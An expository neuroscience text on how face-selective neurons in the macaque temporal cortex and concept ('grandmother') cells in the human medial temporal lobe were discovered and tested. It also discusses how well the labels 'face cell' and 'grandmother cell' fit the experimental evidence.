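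In a memoir published by the Society for Neuroscience, Gross recalled that the draft of their first report, in 1969, left out the hand neuron. Hans-Lukas Teuber, a neuropsychologist who had employed Gross at MIT, read the draft and urged them to include it. For about 12 years, nobody tried to replicate the finding or dispute it in print. Gross attributed this to their sparse measurements and odd stimuli, which included a toilet brush that many inferotemporal neurons responded to. He also explained that the team noticed the response to a hand because Lettvin's laboratory had been down the hall at MIT and because Gross had visited the Polish scientist Jerzy Konorski, who had predicted neurons for faces and body parts in this region.

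Zimmer writes in *Can a Single Neuron Tell Halle Berry From Grandma Esther?* that Gross resisted the names "hand cell" and "face cell", even as other people cited the neurons as evidence for grandmother cells. Gross's own papers suggest why. The 1972 paper refers only to "units" with complex trigger features, and just three of its units preferred hand-like shapes. In *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (2002), Gross pointed out that even the most selective face cells usually fire to a variety of individual faces, if more weakly, and that they differ in which aspects of a face excite them. He thought the cells worked in groups. He did use both names in the memoir, often in inverted commas.

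### Controlled tests in the early 1980s

Charles Bruce, Robert Desimone and Gross described more face-selective neurons in 1981. These were in the superior temporal sulcus, a long groove along the upper edge of the inferotemporal cortex, in an area where some neurons also respond to sounds or touch. Faces excite monkeys, so this location raised the possibility that the neurons were responding to excitement rather than to the faces themselves.

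Perrett, Rolls and Caan (1982), in *Visual Neurones Responsive to Faces in the Monkey Temporal Cortex*, tested this possibility in alert monkeys. A shutter opened for a second to reveal a real face, a photograph or one of more than 1,000 household and laboratory objects. Of 497 neurons, at least 48 responded to faces two to ten times as strongly as to anything else. Perrett and colleagues then tried to startle the monkeys with loud noises, touches on the leg, a puff of air and a model snake. Skin conductance showed that these stimuli aroused the monkeys more than faces did, but the face cells responded to them weakly or not at all. Teaching a monkey that a face meant fruit juice or salt water did not change the cells' responses.

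The neurons also kept responding when a face was upside down, tinted or ten times further away. But turning the head to profile reduced or abolished the response in about two-thirds of the cells.

When the team covered parts of the face, the cells responded differently. One fired to the eyes alone and stopped when a bar hid them. Another responded to the mouth and hair but not the eyes. A third responded well to any of several features, and a fourth responded only to the whole face. Three of the four cells tested with cut-up photographs responded more strongly when the features were in their proper places. All these cells met the same criterion for face cells, so the name covers cells that follow several different rules for responding.

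Desimone, Albright and colleagues (1984), in *Stimulus-Selective Properties of Inferior Temporal Neurons in the Macaque*, asked how common such neurons are. They tested each neuron with bars and edges and then with 14 solid objects, including a plastic head, a hand, a banana, a snake and several brushes. Of 151 neurons, 110 responded well enough to study, and 44 of those responded similarly to every stimulus. The other 66 responded more strongly to some stimuli than to others, but most of them responded at least weakly to all of them. Only five of the 151 seemed selective for a particular kind of object, two for hands and three for faces.

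A computer then presented variations on the hand to one of the hand cells in random order, which removed the guesswork of 1972.

| Stimulus | Response of the hand cell |
|---|---|
| Model of a human hand, front or back | Strong |
| White cut-out of a human hand | Strong, slightly weaker than to the model |
| Cut-out of a monkey's hand | Good |
| Photograph of the hand model, cut up and rearranged | Small |
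| Cut-outs with parallel bars or spokes in place of fingers | None |
| Monkey's hand with the gaps between the fingers filled in | None |
| Model of a face | None |

The cut-outs with bars rule out a preference for stripes, and the filled-in hand shows that the gaps between the fingers were essential. Unlike the 1972 neuron, this one responded to hands at any orientation. Its response to the plain white cut-out also fits *Effect of silhouetting and inversion on view invariance* (Ratan Murty and Arun, 2017), which found that inferotemporal responses to natural objects match responses to their silhouettes at first, but less closely later.

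Desimone and colleagues moved their electrodes to a small zone in the superior temporal sulcus to find more face cells. There, 17 of 50 neurons responded strongly to the model face and weakly or not at all to everything else. In one typical cell, removing the eyes, the snout or the colour from a picture of a monkey's face each cut the response by about 40 per cent, and rearranging the features cut it far more. Other cells preferred profiles, and no face cell responded to only one face.

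### Tanaka's reduction method

Few inferotemporal neurons were selective for faces or hands, and Desimone and colleagues had to leave 28 of their 66 selective neurons unclassified because they couldn't tell what the effective objects had in common. From the late 1980s Keiji Tanaka and colleagues in Japan used a systematic method for such cases:

1. Show the neuron a large collection of solid objects, such as models of animals and plants, and note which ones excite it.
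2. Show pictures of those objects on a screen and choose the most effective.
3. Simplify the picture in one respect, for instance by removing its colour, its texture or one of its parts.
4. If the response holds up, keep the simpler picture and simplify it again. If the response drops, restore what was removed and try something else.
5. Stop when every further simplification weakens the response. What remains is the neuron's "critical feature".

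One neuron that responded to a tiger's head responded just as well to a white square with two black bars on it. Someone who had stopped at the second step might have called it a tiger cell. Tanaka's results suggested that most inferotemporal neurons respond to moderately complex features shared by many objects, and that the brain identifies an object from the combination of neurons the object excites.

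The method assumes that the critical feature is present in the best object of the starting collection, and that simplifying a picture only removes things from the neuron's input. It also follows only one sequence of simplifications, and the order can mislead. One of Perrett's face cells responded to any of several features, so it would keep responding after the first was removed, and might be labelled a mouth cell if the experimenter removed the eyes first or an eye cell if the mouth was removed first. Small losses can also add up unnoticed if the experimenter compares each picture only with the one before. After five simplifications that each reduce the response by 10 per cent, the final picture will produce 59 per cent of the original response.

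Kazushige Tsunoda and colleagues found a problem with the assumption about removing parts of an object. In *Complex objects are represented in macaque inferotemporal cortex by the combination of feature columns* (2001), they used a camera to map which spots of cortex became active. A simplified object usually activated some of the same spots as the whole object, but sometimes it also activated new ones. Part of the whole object must have been suppressing the neurons in those new spots, and this suppression is missed when researchers test only for the features a neuron needs.

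The reduction would have stopped at once for the typical face cell in Desimone's study, because every removal weakened the response. The whole face would then have counted as the critical feature. But this would mean only that no simplification of that picture evoked as strong a response. A picture that nobody would reach by simplifying a face might evoke a stronger one.

### Face patches

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany neural activity, let physiologists look for face cells before inserting an electrode. A face patch is a region of cortex, usually a few millimetres across, that responds more to faces than to other objects in fMRI scans. Macaques typically have about six in each half of the brain.

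Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and colleagues recorded inside one patch and found that 97 per cent of the visually responsive neurons preferred faces (*A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, 2006). The 1984 survey had found 2 per cent, and recordings from the zone in the sulcus had found 34 per cent, so how rare face cells seemed depended heavily on where researchers put the electrode. In Scientific American's *How the Brain Reads Faces*, Tsao describes her surprise at hearing cell after cell respond strongly to faces and very little to other objects, because she had expected cells selective for particular individuals.

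Researchers often define a face cell by an index of the same form as the one Ewert used for toads:

(F − O) ÷ (F + O)

F is the average response to faces and O the average response to other objects. A common threshold is one-third, which a cell reaches when F is twice O. A cell that fires 40 spikes a second to faces and 20 to other objects qualifies. Most cells in the patch are much more selective, but some of them also respond to clocks and apples, which are round.

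Primates have many face cells and few cells for other objects. In a 2002 essay, Gross suggested that this is because monkeys need to tell faces apart more than they need to tell bananas apart, and because faces resemble one another more closely than most things a monkey must distinguish. Gross thought that if monkeys had needed to recognize individual bananas, they would probably have groups of banana cells with graded responses to different bananas.

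### Position along an axis

A cell that responds to every face might only signal that a face is present. Tsao and Livingstone (2008), in *Mechanisms of Face Perception*, distinguish detecting a face from measuring how it differs from other faces. Detecting a face first is useful because it separates the face from its background and helps align it for measurement. The measurements must then be fine enough to tell individuals apart.

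Le Chang and Tsao worked out how face cells might do the measuring in *The Code for Facial Identity in the Primate Brain* (2017). They described faces by 50 numbers, 25 for shape (such as the width of the face and the position of the eyes) and 25 for appearance (such as skin tone and texture), generated 2,000 realistic faces from these numbers, and recorded the responses of cells in several face patches. A simple formula described most cells well:

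r = b + w · x

Here r is the firing rate, x is the list of numbers describing a face, each measured as a difference from the average face, and b is the firing rate for the average face. The list w gives the effect of each number on the cell's firing rate. This is the same weighted sum that defines a filter, but with measurements of a face instead of points of light. If each face is a point in a 50-dimensional space, w gives the direction of a line through that space, called the cell's axis, and the firing rate depends only on how far along that axis the face lies.

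The formula makes a surprising prediction, which is easiest to see with two numbers instead of 50. Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = 20.

| Face | Numbers, x | w · x | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 10 | 30 |
| B | (6, −2) | 10 | 30 |
| C | (5, 5) | 35 | 55 |

Faces B and C are both 5 units from face A. The step from A to C runs along the axis and adds 25 spikes. The step from A to B is (4, −3), which is at right angles to the axis because 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0, so it adds none. When 50 numbers describe a face, it can change in 49 independent directions without changing the response.

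Chang and Tsao tested this by finding each cell's axis and then constructing faces that differed only at right angles to it. These faces looked very different to a person, but the cell responded the same way to all of them. A cell that stored a particular face, and fired less the more another face differed from it, would have responded less to most of them. They could also use the combined responses of about 200 cells to reconstruct, with considerable accuracy, the face the monkey was looking at.

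On this account, naming a cell by the face it prefers cannot work, because a cell with a straight-line response has no preferred face. A face further along the axis always produces more spikes, at least until the firing rate levels off. The face that produces the strongest response is just the one furthest along the axis in the set tested, and countless other faces at the same position would produce the same response.

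The experiment used only faces, though, so it couldn't show whether the axis is specific to them.

### What other objects reveal

The usual view is that primates have specialised circuits for faces. In a survey of the field, Yovel (2024) says that these circuits and their cells support face recognition. Kasper Vinken, Jacob Prince, Talia Konkle and Margaret Livingstone challenged part of this view in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific* (2023). They recorded in and around face patches while macaques looked at hundreds of objects that weren't faces. If face cells detected eyes, noses and mouths in the right arrangement, their weak responses to other objects should contain little information. But a cell's pattern of responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. The pattern also revealed aspects of the cell's tuning that its responses to faces did not.

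Roundness and colour did not explain the relationship. Measurements from an artificial network trained to recognise objects in general explained it better than those from a network trained to recognise faces. Vinken and colleagues concluded that each cell has an axis in a space of all objects, and that faces happen to lie far along the axes of face cells. They criticised the practice of studying only the most effective stimulus.

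This is a serious problem for the idea that a face cell is a detector whose weak responses are errors. Faces still excite these cells most, and the cells still cluster in patches, so it does not show that faces are unimportant to them. In their editorial *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe*, Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025) say that inferotemporal neurons tend to be narrowly tuned to complex conjunctions of features. But Vinken's graded responses, like the weak responses to every object in the 1984 survey, fit better with broad tuning. They also note that learning can alter the activity of inferotemporal neurons, so an axis measured one year may not be quite the same the next.

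The two axis accounts may each describe a different part of the response. In *Rapid, concerted switching of the neural code in inferotemporal cortex* (2023), Yuelin Shi, Dasheng Bi and colleagues in Tsao's laboratory followed face cells over time after a picture appeared. At first the cells used a code that applied to objects generally and was good for detecting faces. Then, only if the picture was a face, the whole population switched within about 20 milliseconds to a code that distinguished one face from another. Detection and measurement would then be two stages in the same neurons. Most tuning curves plot an average over the entire response, which would combine the two stages.

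### Images evolved to excite face cells

Alexandra Bardon, Will Xiao and colleagues tested the name more directly in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features* (2022). They used images that a computer program had evolved for individual neurons in macaques. The program generates a set of images, records how strongly a neuron responds to each, and breeds the next set from those that drew the strongest responses. An artificial neural network produces the images and isn't limited to real objects, so the search can reach images that no collection of photographs would contain. Unlike Tanaka's method, it doesn't start from an object.

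Images evolved for face cells excited those cells strongly, but Bardon and colleagues found that people consistently judged the images to be different from real faces. They looked only slightly more like faces than images evolved for other neurons. Among ordinary photographs, the ones people rated as more face-like excited face cells more. This relationship did not hold among the evolved images, which produced high firing rates but received low ratings.

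"Face" is therefore a good summary of what excites these cells among photographs, but not across all possible images. How much this matters depends on what a monkey is likely to see. An evolved image is artificial, even though no experimenter chose its contents, and a false alarm does the animal no harm if the thing that triggers it never occurs outside the laboratory.

Ordinary objects can produce similar mismatches. In *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces* (2024), Saloni Sharma and colleagues showed monkeys photographs of objects that look like faces to people, such as a house with two windows for eyes. Face cells responded selectively to these pictures, but mostly to the parts that stood for eyes, even when those parts appeared without the rest of the face. People needed the overall arrangement to see a face, and how face-like they found a picture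 did not predict the cells' responses.

### Scenes and films

In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face* (2020), Michael Arcaro, Carlos Ponce and Margaret Livingstone showed monkeys complex scenes and mapped which parts of each scene made face cells fire. The cells responded to faces, but also to places where the surroundings implied a face, such as above a body, even when something else was there. In some pictures an object hid a person's face, and the cells fired to the object.

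That response is a mistake if "face cell" means a cell that detects a visible arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth. If it means a cell that detects the presence of a face, even a hidden one, then the response to a person whose face was covered was correct, and only the response to a headless body was a mistake. Arcaro and colleagues suggested that the neurons reflect regularities in what monkeys have seen, since faces usually come with bodies. Tests using only isolated faces on a grey screen could not have shown this.

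Most experiments prevent or ignore a monkey's eye movements. In *Feature-selective responses in macaque visual cortex follow eye movements during natural vision* (2024), Will Xiao and colleagues let 13 monkeys look freely at thousands of photographs. Face cells fired when the monkey's gaze brought a face into their receptive fields and fired less when it moved away. This supports the name "face cell", because the preference measured under controlled conditions persisted when the monkeys looked freely.

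The label "face cell" fitted less well when monkeys watched film. In *Single-unit activity during natural vision* (2015), David McMahon and colleagues recorded from the same neurons over many days, in a face patch in the front part of the superior temporal sulcus, while monkeys repeatedly watched videos full of other monkeys. Each neuron responded to the film in much the same way every time, but the activity of neurons a short distance apart in the patch rose and fell at different moments. The two patterns that neurons shared most accounted for only 24 per cent of the population's activity. If every cell had signalled "face", the activity of most of them should have risen and fallen together.

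The strongest shared pattern depended on the layout of the scene as well as on faces. Close-ups of faces produced the strongest responses, while distant faces and close-ups of hindquarters produced weak responses or suppressed the cells. Perrett and colleagues had found that moving a face from 20 centimetres to 2 metres away made little difference, but they had recorded mostly from another part of the sulcus and had shown one face against a plain white screen. A distant face in a film appears alongside bodies and scenery, and the monkey may not be looking at it, so the two results don't directly conflict.

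Timing also affects how face cells respond. For *Temporal continuity shapes visual responses of macaque face patch neurons* (2023), Brian Russ and colleagues cut samples from a five-minute film at one-second intervals. They showed the samples in random order, as moving clips of up to 800 milliseconds or as still frames lasting 100 milliseconds, and compared the cells' responses with their responses to the same moments in the intact film. Breaking up the film strongly changed which moments excited a cell, particularly just after each sample appeared. David, Vinje and Gallant had found that natural timing changed responses in V1 more than natural pictures did. Nearly all the experiments that gave face cells their name used separate pictures, flashed in random order.

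### How far "face cell" passes the four tests

Face cells are most sensitive to faces that are large, fully visible and seen from the angle the cell prefers. Under those conditions, many respond to hundreds of different faces. Sensitivity drops for distant faces in film, for profiles in cells that prefer frontal faces, and for frontal faces in cells that prefer profiles. "Frontal face cell" would be a more accurate name for many neurons in the middle patches.

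How specific a face cell appears depends on the other images used to test it. Most cells in a face patch distinguish faces very well from a typical set of hands, fruit and gadgets. They distinguish faces less well from evolved images or the windows of a house, and a description in terms of features fits the cells better. Their graded responses to ordinary objects reveal the direction of their tuning, so a higher threshold would remove information as well as noise.

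A one-word label fails most clearly at prediction. From the label "face", we can predict that a cell will respond more to faces on average, but not which of two faces will produce more spikes, which clock will excite the cell, or when in a film the cell will fire and its neighbour will not. An axis predicts which face will produce more spikes and, if it lies in a space of objects, helps predict which clock will excite the cell. Nobody has yet shown that axes measured with still pictures can predict most of a cell's firing during a film.

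The evidence that the brain uses face cells is much stronger than the evidence that it uses bar and edge cells. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (2017), Srivatsun Sadagopan, Wilbert Zarco and Winrich Freiwald trained monkeys to find faces, bodies and other objects in natural scenes, then injected a drug that temporarily silenced one face patch. They report that the monkeys became worse at detecting faces but not bodies or objects, and that silencing areas outside the patch had no such effect. In *Microstimulation of inferotemporal cortex influences face categorization* (2006), Seyed-Reza Afraz, Roozbeh Kiani and Hossein Esteky had monkeys judge whether noisy pictures showed faces. Passing a small current through a cluster of face cells made the monkeys more likely to choose "face".

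These interventions affect thousands of neurons at once, so they are better evidence for the name of the patch than for the name of any one cell. They also suggest that the patch does more than its name implies. In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* (2017), Sebastian Moeller, Trinity Crapse, Le Chang and Tsao stimulated face patches in monkeys. The current strongly distorted how the monkeys saw faces and had no effect on how they saw many other objects, but it did change how they saw a few things that weren't faces, including apples.

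## Grandmother cells and concept cells

A grandmother cell is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person, however she is dressed or photographed, and whose firing is enough to represent her, unlike a face cell, which responds to many faces. The idea began as a serious proposal in 1967 and became famous about two years later as a joke. Physiologists did not record from human neurons selective enough to test it until after 2000.

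### Gnostic units and a surgeon's tale

Jerzy Konorski, the Polish scientist whom Gross had visited, made the serious proposal in *Integrative Activity of the Brain*. He suggested that late in the sensory pathways there are single neurons for complex things such as a face, a hand, an emotional expression or a place, which he called gnostic units. Gross's *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* traces the idea to three kinds of evidence. Hubel and Wiesel had found increasingly selective cells in the first few cortical areas, and had written that no one knew how far this trend continued. Monkeys with damage to the inferotemporal cortex had trouble telling patterns apart. Konorski also knew about agnosias, in which a brain-damaged patient can see but no longer recognises some kind of thing, such as faces. He had treated many head wounds near the Soviet front during the Second World War.

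Konorski expected the units for one kind of thing to lie together in a "gnostic field", so that damage to the field would cause the matching agnosia. The face patches later found in macaques fit this prediction very well. They are much weaker evidence for the units themselves, because damage to a field of cells that each respond to many faces would cause the same agnosia. For at least ten years, nearly everyone who cited Konorski's book cited the parts about learning and ignored the gnostic units.

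The joke about grandmother cells came from Jerome Lettvin, one of the discoverers of the frog's "bug perceivers", who told it to students at MIT. In it, Akakhi Akakhievitch, a neurosurgeon in the Ural mountains, finds some 18,000 neurons that respond only to a mother, whether she is seen in person, in a photograph, in caricature or upside down. He removes them from the brain of Portnoy, the mother-obsessed hero of Philip Roth's novel *Portnoy's Complaint*. Portnoy still understands what a mother is but no longer knows that he had one. He remembers a red dress moving around the house and blintzes on Thursday nights, but not who wore the dress or cooked the blintzes. The surgeon then moves on to grandmother cells.

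Gross dates the tale to 1967 in his abstract but to about 1969 in the article itself. The later date is much more likely, because Roth's novel came out in 1969 and Barwich (2019) also gives that year in *The Value of Failure in Science*. The version Gross prints comes from a letter Lettvin wrote to Barlow in 1995, so some details may have changed in the retelling. In that version, the surgeon has to remove thousands of cells, so even the joke did not depend on there being one cell per person.

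### Barlow's cardinal cells and Marr's objection

In 1890 the psychologist William James imagined a single "pontifical" cell to which all consciousness was attached. Fifty years later the physiologist Charles Sherrington rejected this in favour of a "million-fold democracy" of cells. Barlow's neuron doctrine, published in 1972, fell between the two. He thought that one cell could not represent every aspect of what a person sees, such as a grandmother who is laughing and holding a cake. He proposed that a modest number of "cardinal cells" do this together, named after church cardinals, who are more numerous than popes and rank below them.

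In Barlow's doctrine, each of these high-level neurons stands for something about as complex as the meaning of a word, and the active ones together represent the scene, much as words form a sentence. Few neurons are active at any moment, but Barlow wrote that each "says a lot when it is active". The doctrine therefore drops the idea of one cell per percept but still holds that a single cell's firing means something definite, which Barlow had already expressed with the term "trigger feature".

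The compromise greatly increases the number of percepts that a group of cells can represent. If each of 100 cells stands for one complete percept, they can represent 100 percepts. If each percept instead activates a different set of five cells, they can represent about 75 million. If any combination of cells can be active, the total rises to about 10³⁰, but then a single active cell reveals very little about what the person is seeing.

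David Marr, who studied vision as a problem in computation, had a different objection. In *Vision* (1982), he argued that someone who found a grandmother cell would know that it existed, but not why the brain has such a cell or how earlier cells could be connected to produce one. Roy (2020), in a commentary on Barwich's essay, summarises Marr's position as the view that answers about mind and brain can't be found at the level of single cells.

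Marr was right that a name like "grandmother cell" describes the result of recognition without explaining the process. But this gives no reason to doubt that such cells exist. Finding them would also rule out some theories, such as the theory that every neuron helps represent nearly everything.

### Three claims and the standard objections

People who argue about grandmother cells often have different claims in mind:

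1. The cell responds to only one person or thing.
2. One such cell is enough to represent that person or thing.
3. The cell's firing can be read without knowing what other cells are doing.

Any of these claims can be true without the others. A cell might respond only to your grandmother but fail to respond to her so often that the brain has to combine the signals of a thousand similar cells. The first claim would then be true and the second false. Another cell might fire strongly to her and faintly to her sister. The first claim would be false of that cell, but a strong burst from it alone would still be enough to identify your grandmother.

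The most common objection, that the brain has too few cells to give each thing its own, holds for combinations of objects but not for single objects. The psychologist Irving Biederman estimated that a typical adult recognises between 10,000 and 30,000 objects. The medial temporal lobes, deep in the two sides of the brain, contain on the order of a billion neurons, so every familiar object could have more than 30,000 cells to itself. But 30,000 objects can form about 450 million pairs and 4.5 trillion groups of three, so no brain could keep a separate cell for every scene like a grandmother on a bicycle with a parrot. The objection therefore defeats the first two claims for whole scenes but not for familiar people. It hardly affects the third, since several cells could each stand for one part of the scene.

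Another objection is that neurons die, yet nobody wakes up unable to recognise one particular relative. This would be a problem if only one cell represented each relative. But Gross's definition allows for many grandmother cells with the same responses, and the second claim says only that one of them would be enough, so the brain can have spares. *Grandmother cells much ado about nothing* (2016) found no reported case of a patient who had lost the ability to recognise a single, highly familiar object, and took this as a sign that such cells have no causal role in recognition. However, if thousands of duplicates are scattered among other neurons, a stroke could hardly destroy all of them and spare everything around them.

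New objects seem a more serious difficulty, because nobody is born with a cell for someone they will meet at forty. A defender can reply that the brain has uncommitted cells that can come to represent new people, and there is some evidence for this. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient at the University Hospital Bonn with a neuron that responded to a picture of "Professor Elger" and to his written name. He is presumably Christian Elger, a co-author from the hospital's epilepsy department, whom the patient is unlikely to have known as a child.

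The reply doesn't cover the first few seconds of meeting a stranger. You can see that she is about seventy and looks a bit like your aunt before any cell can have learned to respond to her. Cells that respond to many different people must represent her at that point. If grandmother cells exist, they supplement this more distributed code and can't replace it.

### The Jennifer Aniston and Halle Berry neurons

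*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) revived the debate with recordings from eight people with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes in their brains for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began, and chose the sites on medical grounds alone. Each electrode ended in nine fine wires, eight of which could record spikes from nearby neurons. The recordings came from the hippocampus, the amygdala and other parts of the medial temporal lobe, a region essential for forming lasting memories.

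A patient could spend only about half an hour on each session, so the choice of pictures mattered a great deal. The team worked in three steps:

1. In the morning they showed about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each appeared six times, for one second.
2. They quickly analysed the recordings to find the pictures that had made at least one unit respond.
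3. Later that day they showed between three and eight different pictures of each of those people or things, along with some unrelated pictures.

A unit counted as responding to a picture if its typical number of spikes was at least two and well above its usual level. The team recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons. The other 650 were "multi-units", groups of neurons whose spikes the team could not tell apart. In total, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and on average they responded to only 2.8 per cent of the pictures shown. Of these 132 units, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing: 38 to a person, six to a building, five to an animal and two to a food.

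The most famous unit, in one patient's left hippocampus, responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself. It fired about five spikes between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds after each picture appeared and was otherwise almost silent. It did not respond significantly to any of the other 80 pictures. It scored 1.00, the maximum, for separating these seven pictures from the rest, on the same scale that Johnson and colleagues used for mice and crickets.

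That score, though, depends on an odd decision to count pictures of Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt as "other images". The unit didn't respond to those pictures, and the analysis treated this as correct. A cell whose firing was enough to represent Aniston should fire whenever the patient sees her, even when she is with someone else.

A unit in another patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her masked as Catwoman, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. It also responded to her written name. A photograph and a string of letters have no shape in common, so this unit can't have been responding to a visual feature. The team showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded selectively to both pictures of a person or thing and the written name.

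In perhaps the most interesting result, a multi-unit in one patient responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House, to the words "Sydney Opera", and to pictures of a Baha'i temple that the patient had mistaken for the opera house. The neurons' response followed what the patient believed the building to be.

Caltech (2005) announced in a press release that a single neuron could recognise people, landmarks and objects. Researchers later called such neurons "concept cells", partly because they also fire to the spoken name of the person, landmark or object, as *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* reports.

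### How many things one cell responds to

A cell that responds to one person out of about a hundred probably also responds to many things that nobody tested, so it is probably not a grandmother cell. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 things and the experimenters test 100 of them at random. If a cell responds to just one of the 10,000, they have a 1 per cent chance of including it. If the cell responds to 100 of the 10,000, they have a 37 per cent chance of finding exactly one.

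This reasoning isn't enough by itself, because experimenters notice the cells that respond and can easily forget the silent ones. Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues counted both when they analysed 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients for *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (2006). They estimated what they called sparseness, the share of all the things a person recognises that make a neuron respond. They started by treating every value from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to update this with the number of pictures that drew a response in each session. The average estimate was 0.54 per cent, and the most likely value was 0.23 per cent. With a looser definition of a response, the average rose to 1.2 per cent.

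These percentages sound tiny, but they apply to very large numbers. The table assumes a billion neurons.

| Sparseness | Things per neuron, if the person knows 10,000 | Things per neuron, if the person knows 30,000 | Neurons per thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thing only | 1 | 1 | 33,000 to 100,000 |
| 0.23% | 23 | 69 | 2.3 million |
| 0.54% | 54 | 162 | 5.4 million |
| 1.2% | 120 | 360 | 12 million |

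Waydo and colleagues concluded that each neuron probably responds to between 50 and 150 things, and that each thing activates about five million neurons.

A rough calculation shows why they thought strict grandmother cells were unlikely. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures. If each unit responded to only one of 10,000 things, about 0.4 units would respond per session (42 × 88 ÷ 10,000), but the actual average was 7.9.

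However, the experimenters had chosen pictures of celebrities, landmarks and relatives that the patient knew, and the brain may devote more cells to these than to other familiar things. Strict grandmother cells could explain the result only if the brain devoted about 21 times as many cells to a pictured thing as to the average familiar thing. That is conceivable for a close relative, such as a husband, but less so for a landmark such as the Tower of Pisa.

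The model also fits less well than its authors suggest. With a sparseness of 0.54 per cent, it predicts about 16 responsive units in a typical session, twice the actual number. It also predicts that 2.2 per cent of the pictures will make two or more units respond, but 4.1 per cent did. The model gives all neurons the same sparseness, and both errors would be expected if some neurons instead respond to a fairly large number of things and others to hardly any.

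Very selective cells would also be easy to miss. A cell that responds to one thing in 10,000 has a 99 per cent chance of staying silent through a session of 88 pictures, and Waydo and colleagues point out that most neurons near an electrode are silent throughout. They therefore regard their estimate as an upper limit. They also consider the possibility that these neurons signal that something is recent or familiar, and that the system keeps track of only a few hundred things at a time. In that case, a neuron that responds to 0.54 per cent of them would respond to one or two things.

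If the main estimate is right, a single neuron's firing gives some information about the stimulus but does not identify it. Take a person who knows 20,000 things. One active neuron narrows these down to about 108. If a second neuron is also active, and its preferences are unrelated to the first one's, the remaining candidates are the right thing and, on average, about 0.5 others. A third neuron would almost always be enough to identify the right one. A few neurons together can therefore identify a stimulus, which is close to what Barlow proposed in 1972.

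### Bowers and his critics

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in *Psychological Review* that scientists had dismissed grandmother cells too quickly. Discover (2009) described this as a call to take Lettvin's surgeon seriously. Bowers was defending psychological models in which a single unit stands for each familiar word or object. Critics had long called such models biologically implausible because they seemed to require grandmother cells. These critics preferred parallel distributed processing (PDP) models, in which each unit helps to represent many things and a single unit's activity often can't be interpreted alone.

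Bowers's main argument was that a cell can respond to things it doesn't represent. In a well-known model of reading, each word has its own unit, but similar words excite one another's units. The word "time" partly activates the unit for "tame", which still represents only "tame". Bowers thought a neuron might likewise respond to several people but represent only the one that excites it most. He therefore kept the third claim and dropped the strict form of the first. On this view, Waydo's 50 to 150 things per neuron don't count against grandmother cells, since a neuron could respond weakly to most of them without representing them.

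David Plaut and James McClelland, two leading developers of PDP models, replied in the same journal in 2010. They objected that if a neuron fires to several things and later neurons receive those spikes, there is no good reason to say that the neuron represents only one of them. They also pointed out that highly selective units are compatible with a distributed code, as long as each unit helps represent more than one thing. Quian Quiroga and his colleague Gabriel Kreiman argued in a comment that year that the neurons they had recorded responded too broadly, and were too numerous for each concept, to be grandmother cells. Bowers answered both comments and argued that real neurons are far more selective than the units in most PDP models.

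Bowers was right about that last point, and it is a problem for models in which most units are active most of the time. His distinction between responding and representing is harder to accept without further evidence. An experiment could test it by finding out whether the brain uses a neuron's weaker responses. If the Aniston neuron's spikes help the patient to remember someone else, the neuron helps to represent that person too. Nobody has done this experiment, and recordings alone can't show whether the brain uses those responses.

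By then Barlow had become more sympathetic to the name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* (Roy, 2013) quotes him as writing in 2009 that grandmother cells "can now be recorded from and studied reliably". Roy goes further and argues that the brain uses them widely.

### Associated people, recall and pronouns

According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, further testing soon showed that the Jennifer Aniston neuron, the most famous concept cell, also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in the television series *Friends*. Rey, De Falco and colleagues (2018), in *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization*, studied neurons that responded to more than one thing and found that the things were usually connected in some way for the patient. Most of these neurons responded in the same way to each thing, so one could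 tell from such a neuron's spikes that the patient was looking at someone from *Friends*, for example, but not who it was.

Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, found similar overlap on a larger scale. They recorded 4,917 units in 25 patients who looked at 100 pictures from ten categories. A computer program trained on the neurons' responses to some members of a category could correctly classify members it had not been trained on. This would be impossible if every neuron responded to just one thing, because a new animal would activate none of the neurons that the earlier animals had activated.

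Concept cells also fire when people recall something without seeing it. Hagar Gelbard-Sagiv and colleagues reported in 2008 that some neurons in patients' medial temporal lobes responded selectively to one of a series of film clips, each lasting 5 to 10 seconds. One neuron fired to a clip from *The Simpsons*. Later, the patients described whatever clips came to mind, without pictures or prompts. The same neurons became active again shortly before a patient began to talk about the clip they had responded to.

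Niediek and colleagues repeated this with a better-controlled task. In the evening, 17 patients learned a story built around 6 to 12 pictures that their neurons had already responded to, and then recalled the items in order. Neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more in the five seconds before their preferred picture appeared than before other pictures. Neurons in the parahippocampal cortex did not, although many responded to the pictures. Two neurons that respond to the same photograph may therefore behave quite differently when the person only thinks of it.

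After patients had learned a story, neurons that responded to its people and objects became active together during deep sleep, but not in the order in which the items had appeared. Niediek and colleagues suggest that this joint activity helps to store the contents of an event, and that something else must store the sequence.

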